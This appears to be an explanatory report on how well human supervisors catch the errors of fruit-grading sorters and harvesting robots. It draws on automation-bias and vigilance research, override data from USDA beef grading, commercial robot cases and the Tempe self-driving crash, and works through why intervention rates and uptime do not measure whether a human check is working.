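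A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it always classifies half-ripe tomatoes as ripe. The model in the tomato dataset produced identical results every time it processed the same images, which its developers describe as an advantage over people. This consistency is useful because a sorting plant can correct a constant error by moving a threshold.

### When two graders agree 85% of the time

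Suppose two people each grade the same 1,000 apples as "pass" or "reject", and they agree on 850. If each apple has a correct grade, exactly one of them is right about each of the other 150. Their average accuracy is then at most 92.5%, which requires them to be right about all 850 apples they agreed on. If they are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each grades about 91.8% of the apples correctly, and they agree on the wrong grade for about 7 apples.

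Their accuracy could be much lower if they both miss the same defects. If 50 of the 850 apples have internal browning that neither person can see, both will pass them, and their average accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. The agreement rate would still be 85%.

It could even arise by chance. Two people who each rejected 8% of the apples at random would agree on about 85% of them, mostly because both would pass nearly all of them. Kappa, the measure of agreement from the pepper study, would then be about zero, whereas the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.53 if each person rejected 20%. But kappa doesn't distinguish random from systematic disagreement, as *Inter- and intra-rater reliability of two aquatic safety skill assessment tools* points out about swimming tests.

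Suppose a sorter replaces one of the graders and the other becomes its supervisor, who grades every apple independently and has the final say. Overriding 150 decisions would be good evidence that the supervisor has real power and isn't simply accepting the machine's answers, but it wouldn't show whether the apples are now better graded. The table shows three situations that would each produce 150 overrides, assuming that the supervisor and the sorter make their mistakes independently.

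| | Supervisor more accurate | Equally accurate | Sorter more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 94% | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Sorter's accuracy | 89.8% | 91.8% | 94% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 96 | 75 | 54 |
| Right decisions overturned | 54 | 75 | 96 |
| Net gain in correct grades | 42 | 0 | −42 |

In the middle column, the supervisor corrects 75 mistakes but makes 75 new ones, so the plant pays for a review that doesn't reduce the total. The supervisor's log would look the same in all three cases, and the supervisor would probably feel equally sure of being right.

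The plant could find out which column it is in by cutting the 150 disputed apples to check for browning and measuring any surface blemishes against the limit in the buyer's specification. This would be enough to determine whether the supervisor or the sorter is more accurate, since the two agreed on all the other apples. To find mistakes that both made, the plant would also need to cut and measure some of the 850 undisputed apples.

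An easier first step is to mix the disputed apples with others and have the supervisor grade them again without seeing the earlier grades. A supervisor who is 91.8% accurate and makes random mistakes each time would give the same grade twice only about 85% of the time. Such a supervisor disagrees with the sorter no more often than with their own earlier grades, and would drop some of the overrides when grading again.

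The direction of the overrides also helps explain the disagreement. If the supervisor changed 75 apples from "pass" to "reject" and 75 the other way, the disagreement is mostly noise or specific to individual apples. If all 150 went from "pass" to "reject", the supervisor is applying a stricter criterion than the sorter. The plant should then decide which criterion the buyer wants and, if it is the supervisor's, change the sorter's threshold so the supervisor doesn't have to keep making the same correction.

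This comparison works only if the supervisor sees both the accepted and the rejected fruit. A person stationed at the accepted belt can only reject more apples, so the log will make the sorter look too lenient even if it is too strict. NIAB's *Accurate grading/assessment*, a guide for packing houses, advises quality controllers to check first-class, second-class and rejected fruit, because it is easy to grade too strictly when trying to please a demanding retailer. The grower then loses money on good fruit that was rejected, and no customer complains about it.

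## Why do people come to accept the machine's decisions?

The comparison of overrides above assumed that the supervisor grades every apple independently of the sorter. But people who work with a reliable machine tend to accept more of its proposals over time, for several reasons that look alike to an observer. Suppose a strawberry robot outlines each berry on a supervisor's screen before picking it.

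| Mechanism | What happens at the screen | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The supervisor approves a berry with a visible white patch because the robot marked it, or never looks at a ripe berry it left unmarked | Flight simulators and medicine |
| Complacency | The supervisor turns to other work and looks at the screen less often | Flight simulators |
| Vigilance decrement | The supervisor keeps watching but notices less as time passes | Laboratories and factories, with weak support from rice and apples |
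| Rare errors | The supervisor has seen so few bad picks that only a glaring one seems worth refusing, or gives up looking sooner | Laboratories and factories, while a test on oranges found no effect |

The first two are therefore inferences when applied to fruit. They probably occur on farms too, but their size there is a guess.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from a simulated cockpit. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew with and without a computer that monitored the instruments for them. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full design and results of what appears to be the same experiment.

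Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction on the other 6. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch any mistake with a quick look.

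| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the computer handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events noticed among the 6 it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong instructions resisted, out of 6 | 2.1 | None given |
| Overall score out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the computer overlooked 41% of the events it didn't announce, while those without it overlooked 3% of the same events. The students with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They were therefore closer to the deferential approver in the earlier worked example than to the independent one.

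At the same rates, a supervisor of the strawberry robot would approve about two of its three wrong picks and overlook one or two of the four ripe berries it missed. The real figures could be higher, because a half-ripe berry is harder to judge than a gauge, or lower, because the students also had a joystick to manage and a supervisor may have nothing else to do.

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students who had the computer scored five points more over the whole task than those who worked without it, even though the unaided group's total seems to include full credit for the six events on which the others received wrong instructions. The published abstract's conclusion that people did better without the computer is true of the events the computer got wrong.

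Whether a grower would also benefit depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. With the computer, the students gave 11.2 more correct responses on events it handled properly, but 2.3 fewer on events it overlooked and 3.9 fewer on events where it gave wrong instructions. If following a wrong instruction were more than about 2.3 times as bad as missing an event, the students would have been better off without the computer. Picking an unripe berry could easily cost a grower that much more than leaving a ripe one for the next pass.

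The students' supervision improved the score very little. They scored 88.7, while someone who accepted every one of the computer's decisions would have scored 88. The students corrected 5.6 of the computer's 12 mistakes but got 5 of the other 88 events wrong.

The students followed the computer even though they underestimated its accuracy, so too much faith in it doesn't explain their acceptance well. On average, they thought it gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The students who followed the most wrong instructions tended to be those who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66). Students who thought the computer made more mistakes followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Skitka states the opposite in the discussion, but the report's own table shows this pattern. The correlations don't show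 which came first, since people who catch a computer's mistakes naturally come to think it makes more of them.

A person can follow bad advice without looking at the evidence, after looking at it and discounting it, or after looking at it without taking it in. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that they were likely to "remember" seeing signs they expected but that had not been there. This third kind of error is the most awkward for anyone investigating a bad pick, because a supervisor may sincerely remember seeing a fully red strawberry when the fruit was not fully red.

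Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they looked for this link only after seeing the results. Imposing accountability as part of the experiment made no significant difference. The link with felt accountability may exist because naturally careful pilots both feel accountable and check more. Professional training does not guarantee careful checking either, as the knee-scan trial described earlier showed.

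In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, 48 alone and 48 pairs. On average they overlooked 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the 6 wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number, although the second person also had multiplication problems to solve. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't help them notice the unannounced events. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. A supervisor who has learned about automation bias might look harder at the marked berries and still ignore the unmarked ones.

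The result for pairs is surprising because a second person helps in ordinary inspection. Purswell and Hoag's *Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance* cites an experiment in which single inspectors accepted 9% to 16% of defective items and pairs accepted 0% to 3%. A second inspector helps most when the two make different mistakes, but two people who both wait for the same computer to flag a problem will tend to miss the same problems.

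### Watching a reliable machine less closely

The experiment shows that the computer made students overlook events, but not whether they watched the gauges less or watched them just as much and waited to be told. Skitka argues that general complacency wasn't the cause, because the students without a computer noticed nearly all of the same events. But complacency here means a response to a machine that is usually right, so students without a machine wouldn't show it.

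Research on complacency measures how well people notice a machine's failures while busy with something else. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a computer monitored four meters for them. Each ten-minute block included 16 malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any the computer missed.

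For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed the same throughout. It caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every block. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block to the twelfth, people whose computer kept changing caught significantly more of its failures, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. The other group's detection rate stayed low. It improved when the researchers turned the computer off for the last 20 minutes, but it was still lower than that of the people whose computer had kept changing.

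*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the same pattern in 40 people over four half-hour sessions. After about 20 minutes, people whose computer did not change did much worse than the others.

These results differ from the usual picture of complacency, in which people relax because the machine is good. In the 1992 experiment, people whose computer caught 9 malfunctions in 16 were no more alert to its failures than people whose computer caught 14. Their alertness depended instead on whether its performance changed. With only 24 people in four groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of reliability. Even the better computer was less reliable than the strawberry robot in either row. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could persist at 99% reliability or above, but they didn't test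 this.

The effect did not appear when watching the meters was the participants' only task. They caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. A remote supervisor with one screen and no other duties may therefore be much less prone to complacency than an operator who is also driving the machine, changing full bins and looking out for people in the row. But each session lasted half an hour, and a person with nothing else to do for a whole shift is most exposed to the vigilance decrement.

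A separate experiment in the 1992 report gives a rough idea of how much a busy person notices. People ran two tasks by hand while software ran a third and occasionally deviated from its normal behaviour. They reported 50% of the deviations in steering, 40% in monitoring the meters and 25% in managing fuel. Six people supervised each task. They had to remember the deviations until the end of a ten-minute block, so they may have noticed some and then forgotten them.

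People supervising a robot in an orchard might stay more alert than those in these simulators, because the robot's performance changes with sunlight and foliage. A greenhouse with steady light and uniform plants would be closer to the simulator condition in which performance stayed constant. Flight simulator studies can't establish how large the difference would be.

### Fatigue and rest breaks

Even a motivated person with a single task gets worse at watching over time. Purswell and Hoag cite a two-hour vigilance experiment from the 1940s in which Mackworth found error rates of 15.7%, 25.8%, 26.8% and 28.0% in successive half hours. Most of the decline came within the first hour. On a production floor, the error rate of people inspecting metal parts rose from 5.3% to 12.0% within two hours.

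Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded the brain activity of air traffic controllers during two realistic 45-minute simulations, one of them almost fully automated. They could distinguish higher from lower vigilance from the recordings with up to 84% accuracy. This is evidence that experts' vigilance also varies while they supervise automation, but it doesn't show how many problems they missed.

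There is less evidence from produce inspection. The orange tests avoided the start and end of the working day, so they don't show how accuracy changes over a shift. Slaughter and colleagues cite a study by Pang in which inspectors found fewer bruised apples as their break approached. A vigilance decrement would produce this pattern, but so might inspectors losing interest because a break is near.

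He, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid appearance quality of rice based on machine vision and convolutional neural*, compared their rice-grading machine with manual inspection at a Chinese state grain warehouse. Manual accuracy fell from 94.3% for a sample of 800 grains to 85% for a sample of 3,000, which they attribute to fatigue. If manual accuracy was also 94.3% for the first 800 grains of the larger sample, it averaged about 82% for the remaining 2,200.

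The design doesn't isolate fatigue, however. The number of grains and the time spent on them rose together, so the drop in accuracy could also come from other difficulties of grading a large sample, such as losing count or losing one's place. The machine's accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 93.2%, though it can't tire. If the larger sample was equally hard for both, fatigue accounts for at most 7 of the 9.3 percentage points. He and colleagues don't state how many inspectors took part, in what order they graded the samples or whether they rested in between.

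The timings suggest that the inspectors did not rush the large samples. They took 6 minutes for 1,000 grains and 33.5 minutes for 4,000, or 0.36 and 0.50 seconds per grain. They were both slower per grain and less accurate on the larger samples, which fits fatigue better than haste. A convincing test would divide one large sample into equal batches, give them to several inspectors in different orders, and compare the first batch each person graded with the last.

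Rest breaks seem the obvious remedy. In the literature on fruit, Slaughter and colleagues write that inspectors who took a five-minute break every half hour stayed 85% accurate all day, compared with 60% for those who took a ten-minute break every two hours. They credit Purswell and Hoag with observing this, but the two percentages are assumptions in Purswell and Hoag's worked example about factory parts, based on data from a production facility. In the example, an inspector finds 85% of defects in the first half hour after any break and 60% after that, so the average with a ten-minute break every two hours is about 67%.

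The example still shows when frequent breaks are worthwhile. They reduce the working day from 450 to 395 minutes, so Purswell and Hoag calculate that they increase an inspector's output only if accuracy would otherwise fall below 71% after the first half hour. In Mackworth's experiment, accuracy fell from about 84% to about 73%. With those figures, an inspector on the old schedule would find about 3% more defects over the day because of the longer working time.

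That comparison suits factory parts that can wait in a pile. Fruit keeps coming along the belt while the inspector rests, so a packing plant has to bring in a relief worker or stop the line. With a relief worker, the relevant measure is the share of defects caught, which frequent breaks would raise from about 76% to 84% if each break fully restored the inspector. Purswell and Hoag cite Mackworth as showing that five minutes is enough, and that the inspector needn't rest during the break, only stop inspecting. Two people who swapped between the inspection belt and another job every half hour might therefore get much of the benefit without extra idle time.

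Breaks don't improve accuracy in every kind of work. FMLink's *NIOSH Study* describes a test in which 42 data-entry operators at the US tax authority took four extra five-minute breaks a day. They reported less eye soreness and less blurred vision, but typed about as accurately as before. Typing keeps people active, so the operators may not have had a vigilance decrement that breaks could reduce.

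### When almost every decision is right

Even a supervisor who is rested, attentive and sceptical of the robot can miss a larger share of its errors when errors are rare. Slaughter and colleagues cite two studies from the 1960s, by Broadbent and by Harris, in which inspection accuracy fell as defects became less common, though it is not clear that either study involved produce. The orange tests found no such effect, but at least one orange in ten was defective, which is higher than the strawberry robot's share of wrong picks in either row.

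People come to accept the machine's decisions partly because they adjust their criterion for calling an item defective to what they expect to find. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, varied the share of defects in laboratory tests. People could adjust their criterion appropriately with feedback when the share changed between sessions, and with advance warning when it changed during a session.

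An appropriate criterion can be one that catches fewer errors. Suppose a supervisor has a sensitivity of 2.9, like the independent approver in the worked example, and letting a wrong pick through is as bad as refusing a good one. By the formula given earlier, β should then be 12 when 1 pick in 13 is wrong and 159 when 1 in 160 is.

| Per 1,600 picks | 1 in 13 wrong | 1 in 160 wrong |
|---|---|---|
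| Wrong picks | 123 | 10 |
| Share caught with the best criterion | 72% | 38% |
| Wrong picks caught | 89 | 4 |
| Wrong picks let through | 34 | 6 |
| Good picks refused by mistake | 16 | 1 |

The supervisor's eyesight and effort are the same in both columns. When nearly every pick is right, a slightly doubtful berry is still probably ripe, and a supervisor who refused every doubtful berry would reject more good fruit than bad. Urging the supervisor to be stricter would therefore make things worse, unless a wrong pick costs more than a wrong refusal. If it costs five times as much, the best criterion catches 87% of the errors in the first column and 60% in the second. The supervisor has to know about those costs to act on them, and real people may not shift their criterion as far as they should according to the formula.

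Stopping a search early would also lower the catch rate, mainly because the supervisor would overlook things, such as ripe berries that the robot left unmarked. A stricter standard of proof, by contrast, leads a supervisor to refuse fewer picks, both good and bad. A supervisor who has found nothing to add in fifty images would naturally move on quickly from the next one. The orange inspectors found fewer defects when they had less time, but they could not set their own pace. No produce study has shown that people shorten their own searches when defects are rare.

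### Better machines leave harder errors

The table also shows that supervisors save fewer berries as robots improve. The grower is much better off in the second column, where only 6 bad berries reach the tray instead of 34. But the supervisor saves only 4 berries, down from 89, for the same number of decisions. At one pick every 6 seconds, that is about one useful refusal every 40 minutes.

The same holds for the computers in the 1992 flight experiment. If people caught half the malfunctions their computer missed, a person and the better computer would together miss 1 in 16, compared with 3.5 in 16 for a person and the worse computer. Complacency reduces how much a person adds to a good machine, but the good machine is still the safer choice.

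The errors that remain as a detector improves are also likely to be harder to spot. The detector will usually stop making obvious mistakes first, such as marking a green berry in full view, and keep making those caused by shadow or by a white patch on the far side, which are hard for a person to see in the same image. If the supervisor's sensitivity to the remaining errors were 2 instead of 2.9, then even with the best criterion for 1 error in 160, the supervisor would catch only about 6% of them, or fewer than one of the 10.

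Supervisors could end up even further from the truth, because they mostly learn about the errors they catch. Embrey's participants adjusted well when they received feedback, but on a farm nobody tells supervisors which unripe berries they let through. A supervisor who catches 38% of the errors and assumes there were no others will think the robot is wrong about once in 320 picks, even though that count includes good picks refused by mistake. If the supervisor then adopted the best criterion for a robot that reliable, they would catch only 29% of the errors, and the robot would seem even more reliable.

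## What do robots in commercial use show about human supervision?

The supervisor in the last example thinks the robot makes fewer errors than it does, because nobody counts the ones that get through. Similarly, companies publish farm robots' picking speeds, working hours and the number of machines one person can run, but seldom how many wrong decisions that person catches. Parcel warehouses, beef plants and the investigation of a fatal self-driving-car crash provide better records, though none of them involves fruit.

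### Strawberry robots

The Israeli company DailyRobotics claims that one operator can manage up to eight of its strawberry robots, according to AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*. The company planned to deploy the first robots with a Californian customer in April 2026. It says each robot picks about 30 kilograms an hour, grades every berry by size, surface defects and colour, and puts it straight into a retail box.

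At that rate the operator can't be checking every berry. If a strawberry weighs 20 grams, eight robots pick 12,000 an hour. A person who only checked berries, at 7 seconds each, could check 514 an hour, or about 4%. A mobile interface gives the operator diagnostics, error logs and remote controls, so the job appears to be mainly keeping the machines running. DailyRobotics reports a bruising rate of about 4% in recent field tests, but AgFunderNews gives no figure for unripe berries picked or for mistakes that an operator stopped. Because the berries go directly into retail boxes, a grower who wanted a person to check them would have to add that step.

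Other companies make similar claims. Future Farming reports that one operator can control up to three of Advanced.Farm's strawberry harvesters. The Engineer's *Fieldwork Robotics launches latest harvesting robot with improved accuracy and speed* describes one operator running several berry-picking robots across a field. Fieldwork also says its spectral sensing removes human bias from judging ripeness, but an operator would struggle to check the result by eye.

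An operator may be able to supervise eight robots instead of three because the robots need less help or because the operator checks less of what they do, so the higher ratio doesn't show that supervision works better. Even simple production figures can be unreliable. Future Farming gives the capacity of Advanced.Farm's machine as 17,000 berries or 45 kilograms an hour, which would make the average strawberry weigh less than 3 grams.

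### Autonomous tractors

John Deere's driverless tractors, which prepare fields for planting, have a clearer procedure for involving a person. Cameras cover the ground all around the tractor, and it stops when its software detects a possible obstacle. In 2023, according to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, a remote worker at SparkAI, a company Deere had bought, then judged whether the obstacle was real. If it wasn't, the tractor restarted without anyone alerting the farmer. The farmer decided what to do about real obstacles and, at the end of the job, received a report on the stops. Deere had fewer than 50 of these tractors on farms, and the article doesn't give the number that each remote worker covered.

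The arrangement may have changed since. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025*, Deere's chief technology officer says the system has no teleoperator and that people interact with it through a mobile device. He may have meant only that no one drives the tractor remotely, in which case remote staff could still clear false stops. Deere tells farmers that they will receive an alert if the tractor senses an obstacle or a mechanical problem, and that they can watch live video at any time.

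Both versions rely on referral. When the tractor stops, a person checks whether the obstacle is real or a false alarm. If the software mistakes a rock for soil, the tractor doesn't stop, nobody receives an alert, and the report at the end of the job doesn't mention the rock. A farmer could spot it on the live video, but most people who buy a driverless tractor want to spend that time doing something else.

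The number of stops can also fall for reasons unrelated to how well people supervise the machines. Deere's tractors used to stop for birds, until engineers added an image category for birds and programmed the tractors to keep going. Reichenberger (2025), in *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*, reports that about 100 farms use the system, and that experienced users now plan their fields around the wind because debris blowing past the cameras makes the tractor stop. Both changes save time, but fewer stops wouldn't show whether the tractor had also started to miss real obstacles.

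Referring decisions to a person suits a tractor because the tractor can safely wait while someone looks at a picture. A harvesting robot could also wait when it can't reach a fruit, but it wouldn't stop for a half-white strawberry that it confidently classifies as ripe.

### A blueberry packhouse

H&A Farms no longer has inspectors make a last check after the optical sorter on one of its seven blueberry lines. Up to six people had worked at the line's inspection table, according to ProFood World's *H&A Farms Automates Blueberry Inspection to Keep Pace with Quality Demands*. A new sorter from the supplier WECO now rolls the berries past cameras, takes up to 16 images of each, and uses air jets to separate defective and extra-large berries from the rest. The company's president says the machine removes defects better and has more than doubled the line's throughput. The article includes no defect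 counts from before or after the change.

The inspectors probably couldn't have examined most of the berries anyway. WECO rates the sorter at up to 8,000 pounds (3,600 kilograms) an hour, or about 500 berries a second if each weighs 2 grams. Even at a quarter of that speed, six people would each have had to check about 20 berries a second. But people at a table can notice larger problems, such as a run of mouldy fruit getting past a blocked air jet.

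Staff now control the line mainly through the sorter's settings, for example by defining a jumbo berry as 18 millimetres or more for one customer and 20 for another. The sorter also records quality data, which H&A uses to compare varieties and growing blocks. A sudden change in these data could prompt someone to look at the fruit, but the data wouldn't show a type of defect that the sorter doesn't recognise, because the sorter would count those berries as sound.

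### Parcel picking

Plus One Robotics supplies vision software for robots that pick parcels in warehouses. When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, a remote worker sees the robot's camera image and chooses which parcel to pick next. The company's chief executive told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that this usually takes about six seconds and is unlikely to get much faster.

The robots have to complete at least 25 cycles a minute, or one every 2.4 seconds. By the earlier fan-out formula, one person could serve at most 20 robots if the robots referred 2% of their picks, or 40 if they referred 1%. The real limit would be lower because requests arrive irregularly. In the article, Plus One doesn't give its referral rate or the number of robots each person serves.

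Since the six seconds can't shrink much, the company wants the robots to request help less often. It trains the software on past interventions so that it recognizes more packages, which is an improvement if the software then makes the right choice. But any company could also reduce requests by lowering the confidence threshold, and its robots would then make more doubtful picks without human help, so a drop in requests per robot doesn't by itself show that the software has improved.

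Plus One also has a check that doesn't depend on the robot's confidence. A second camera looks at where the robot put the parcel, and can detect when the robot has picked up two at once. For some customers, the conveyor then runs backwards and drops the parcels into a reject bin, where an employee deals with them while the robot keeps working. A camera above a harvesting robot's tray could similarly catch some mistakes the robot makes with high confidence. It would keep an unripe strawberry out of the box, but only after the robot had picked it.

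The company's staff also sort through the interventions before using them for training, because some show situations that the robot shouldn't learn to handle. Fruit growers would need to be at least as careful. If a supervisor approved unripe berries and the robot maker trained the robot on those approvals, it would learn to pick more unripe berries.

A remote worker can usually see from the image whether there is a parcel to pick, but a strawberry's ripeness may depend on the side facing away from the camera. So although Plus One's experience shows that fast referral is practical, it doesn't show how accurately a supervisor would judge ripeness.

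### Camera grading of beef

US beef plants have the most extensive record of people overriding a machine. USDA graders sort carcasses into grades such as Prime, Choice and Select, largely by marbling, the flecks of fat in the ribeye muscle. Before graders had cameras, GAO's 1978 audit *Department of Agriculture's Beef Grading* found that 21% of 2,215 carcasses had the wrong grade, usually too high.

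The USDA approved two camera systems in 2006. They had matched the marbling scores of a five-member expert panel, but according to Beef Research, they gave lower scores than graders in the plants did. The difference was large enough that the industry didn't adopt the systems at first. More recently, The Cattle Site's *USDA brings technology to beef grading* reported that about 60% of grading was done or aided by technology.

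For years, graders had only limited power to correct the camera. They could originally override it only if they thought its marbling score was wrong by at least 100 points, the full width of the Select grade. In the USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *USDA Beef Carcass Grading Instrument Enhanced Grading (IEG) Program* (2026), Select starts at a score of 300, Choice at 400 and Prime at 700. A carcass that the camera scored at 420 therefore stayed in Choice even if the grader thought it deserved 340. Audit text posted on the blog War on Bacteria (2013) describes graders' frustration with this rule.

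The USDA later reduced the limit to 40 points. *Post Implementation Override Study* (Yates and Horne, 2016) then counted overrides among the 4,364,011 carcasses that ten plants graded over six months.

| Share of carcasses overridden | First week | Last week | All six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a lower grade | 1.28% | 0.67% | 0.77% |
| Moved to a higher grade | 0.35% | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Total | 1.63% | 0.81% | 0.94% |

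The override rate halved, but the cameras hadn't measurably improved. Plants tested them before each shift on cards with known marbling scores, and the results were almost unrelated to the number of overrides. Yates and Horne think the graders initially behaved differently because they knew someone was counting, and gradually returned to their usual habits. A test card is easier to read than a carcass with bone dust on it, so the cameras could still have changed in ways the cards didn't reveal.

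The rate also varied widely between plants. Among the four that ran a single shift, graders moved 0.001%, 0.003%, 0.239% and 0.586% of carcasses to a higher grade. At one of the larger plants, they did this once in six months. Differences in the cattle that plants buy are unlikely to explain a several-hundredfold gap, so graders at some plants probably used the override much more readily than graders at others.

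Like the apple overrides, these figures don't show how many grades were wrong. The later graders may have let more of the camera's mistakes through, as the research on complacency would suggest, or the earlier graders may have overridden correct grades. A review described in The National Provisioner found that cameras judge marbling much more consistently than people, so the second explanation is plausible too.

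A sudden rise in overrides can still be a useful warning. AgInfo's *USDA Says Graders Can Override Camera Errors* describes an updated camera that didn't work as expected. Graders overrode it more often than normal, and the USDA adjusted it. The graders were evidently still judging for themselves, although it is unknown how many bad grades they missed.

Since July 2024, plants have had to send the USDA data on every carcass a camera grades. When a grader overrides the camera, they also report the type and size of the override and supply the camera's images. The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Data Requirements* (2024) explains that totals weren't detailed enough to identify the causes of problems. The new records should help engineers understand the errors that graders catch, but a carcass with an error that the grader missed looks the same in the records as one graded correctly.

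A programme that lets trained plant employees grade with the camera deals with this by having a USDA grader check samples of their work. Under the rules that took effect in May 2026, a plant that handles more than 2,200 cattle in a shift normally has 200 carcasses checked. Minor defects count as half, and the shift passes with a total of up to 11 and fails with 12. A failure leads to stricter limits, and if the plant fails again, USDA graders take over for a week. A shift that just passes could still contain more than 100 misgraded carcasses, but the USDA would have an estimate of the number from the sample.

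Such close supervision is easier with beef than with fruit. At 2,200 carcasses in an eight-hour shift, one arrives every 13 seconds, and each is worth enough to pay for someone to watch it. Carcasses also have an official grade that an expert can check afterwards. Fruit growers can't use the 0.94% figure as a target for supervisors, but they can learn from how much it depended on the plant, the rules and whether anyone was counting.

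### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), concludes that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

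The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car's system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it was designed to rely on the operator to act at that point.

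The Uber safety driver's employment record contained no warning signs. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary history, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which it could judge without measuring whether she watched the road.

Uber could have measured its operators' attention, because each car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. In the 11 months to February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators through these reviews who had broken the company's phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

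About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, but the remaining operator now had to do this as well as watch the road. There was also no colleague who might have objected to the phone. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

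The operator had the authority to intervene, a clear view and enough time, so the crash shows that these aren't enough unless someone makes sure the supervisor is watching. A grower can't use it to estimate how often supervisors stop watching, because it is a single case that became known through its terrible outcome. A similar lapse by someone supervising a strawberry robot would only put some unripe berries in a box, and nobody would investigate.

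### Why intervention rates and uptime don't measure a check

An intervention rate is the share of decisions that a person changes or handles. For a supervisor who can stop a robot's picks, it has two parts:

intervention rate = (share of picks that are wrong × share of those stopped) + (share of picks that are right × share of those stopped)

Suppose the robots on two farms each propose 10,000 picks, and their supervisors each stop 200 of them. Both farms have a 2% intervention rate, but one could have a good robot with an attentive supervisor and the other a bad robot with an inattentive one.

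| | Farm A | Farm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picks proposed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Wrong picks stopped | 190 | 190 |
| Good picks stopped by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Intervention rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of wrong picks stopped | 76% | 19% |
| Wrong picks that nobody stopped | 60 | 810 |

Both supervisors are right about 95% of the picks they stop, so even a careful review of every intervention wouldn't reveal the difference between them. If Farm B's supervisor became less attentive and stopped only 100 picks, the intervention rate would fall to 1%. The robot's maker could present the lower rate as progress, and the supervisor would have less work.

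Referral has the same problem, because even if a supervisor decides every referred pick correctly, the robot can still make wrong picks that it didn't refer.

Uptime, the share of planned working time in which a machine is available, is even weaker evidence about human checking. Fruitnet reports that more than 150 Saga Robotics robots achieved 97% uptime in 2025. These robots treat crops with ultraviolet light and collect data, jobs for which reliability is very important. But a harvesting robot could have the same uptime while picking unripe strawberries, and a supervisor who stopped it to investigate would lower that uptime.

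The two farms differ in the 9,800 picks that each supervisor let through. If someone examined 200 of these at random from each farm, they would find about 1 wrong pick on Farm A and 17 on Farm B.

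## How can an approval step be designed to catch errors?

Checking 200 of the unstopped picks would distinguish Farm A from Farm B, but only after the berries have been picked. An approval step needs some checks before the machine acts and others to find what those checks miss. Growers and packers can refer uncertain cases to a person, audit decisions at random, have the person judge before seeing the machine's answer, and plant errors to see who catches them. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from airports, medicine and plant-health inspection.

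### Referring the uncertain cases

Referral helps when the machine can detect its own difficulty and the person has better evidence. CANOPIES, an EU-funded project on robots for table-grape vineyards, has tried this outdoors. *Perception-Driven Shared Control Architecture for Agricultural Robots Performing Harvesting Tasks*, by Palmieri, Di Lillo and colleagues, describes a robot that harvests a bunch by finding and cutting its stalk. The robot looks for the stalk with a camera in its head, then moves an arm closer and looks again with a camera on its wrist. If both attempts fail, it asks for help through a loudspeaker and lets a person guide the cutter to the stalk by hand. Three seconds after the person lets go, the robot takes over again, cuts the bunch and puts it in a container.

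The team describes one such harvest in Italy in September 2023, in which leaves hid the bunch and the robot was in hand-guiding mode for about 38 seconds. In another version, described in *A Simple and Effective Human-Robot Shared Control Approach for Agricultural Robots*, the person first steers the robot's arm from a distance, using motion sensors strapped to their own arm, to give the wrist camera a better view. The person takes hold of the robot only after four failed attempts. The team tested this version indoors with fake grapes and leaves. These demonstrations show that the handover works, but they do not measure how many errors it prevents.

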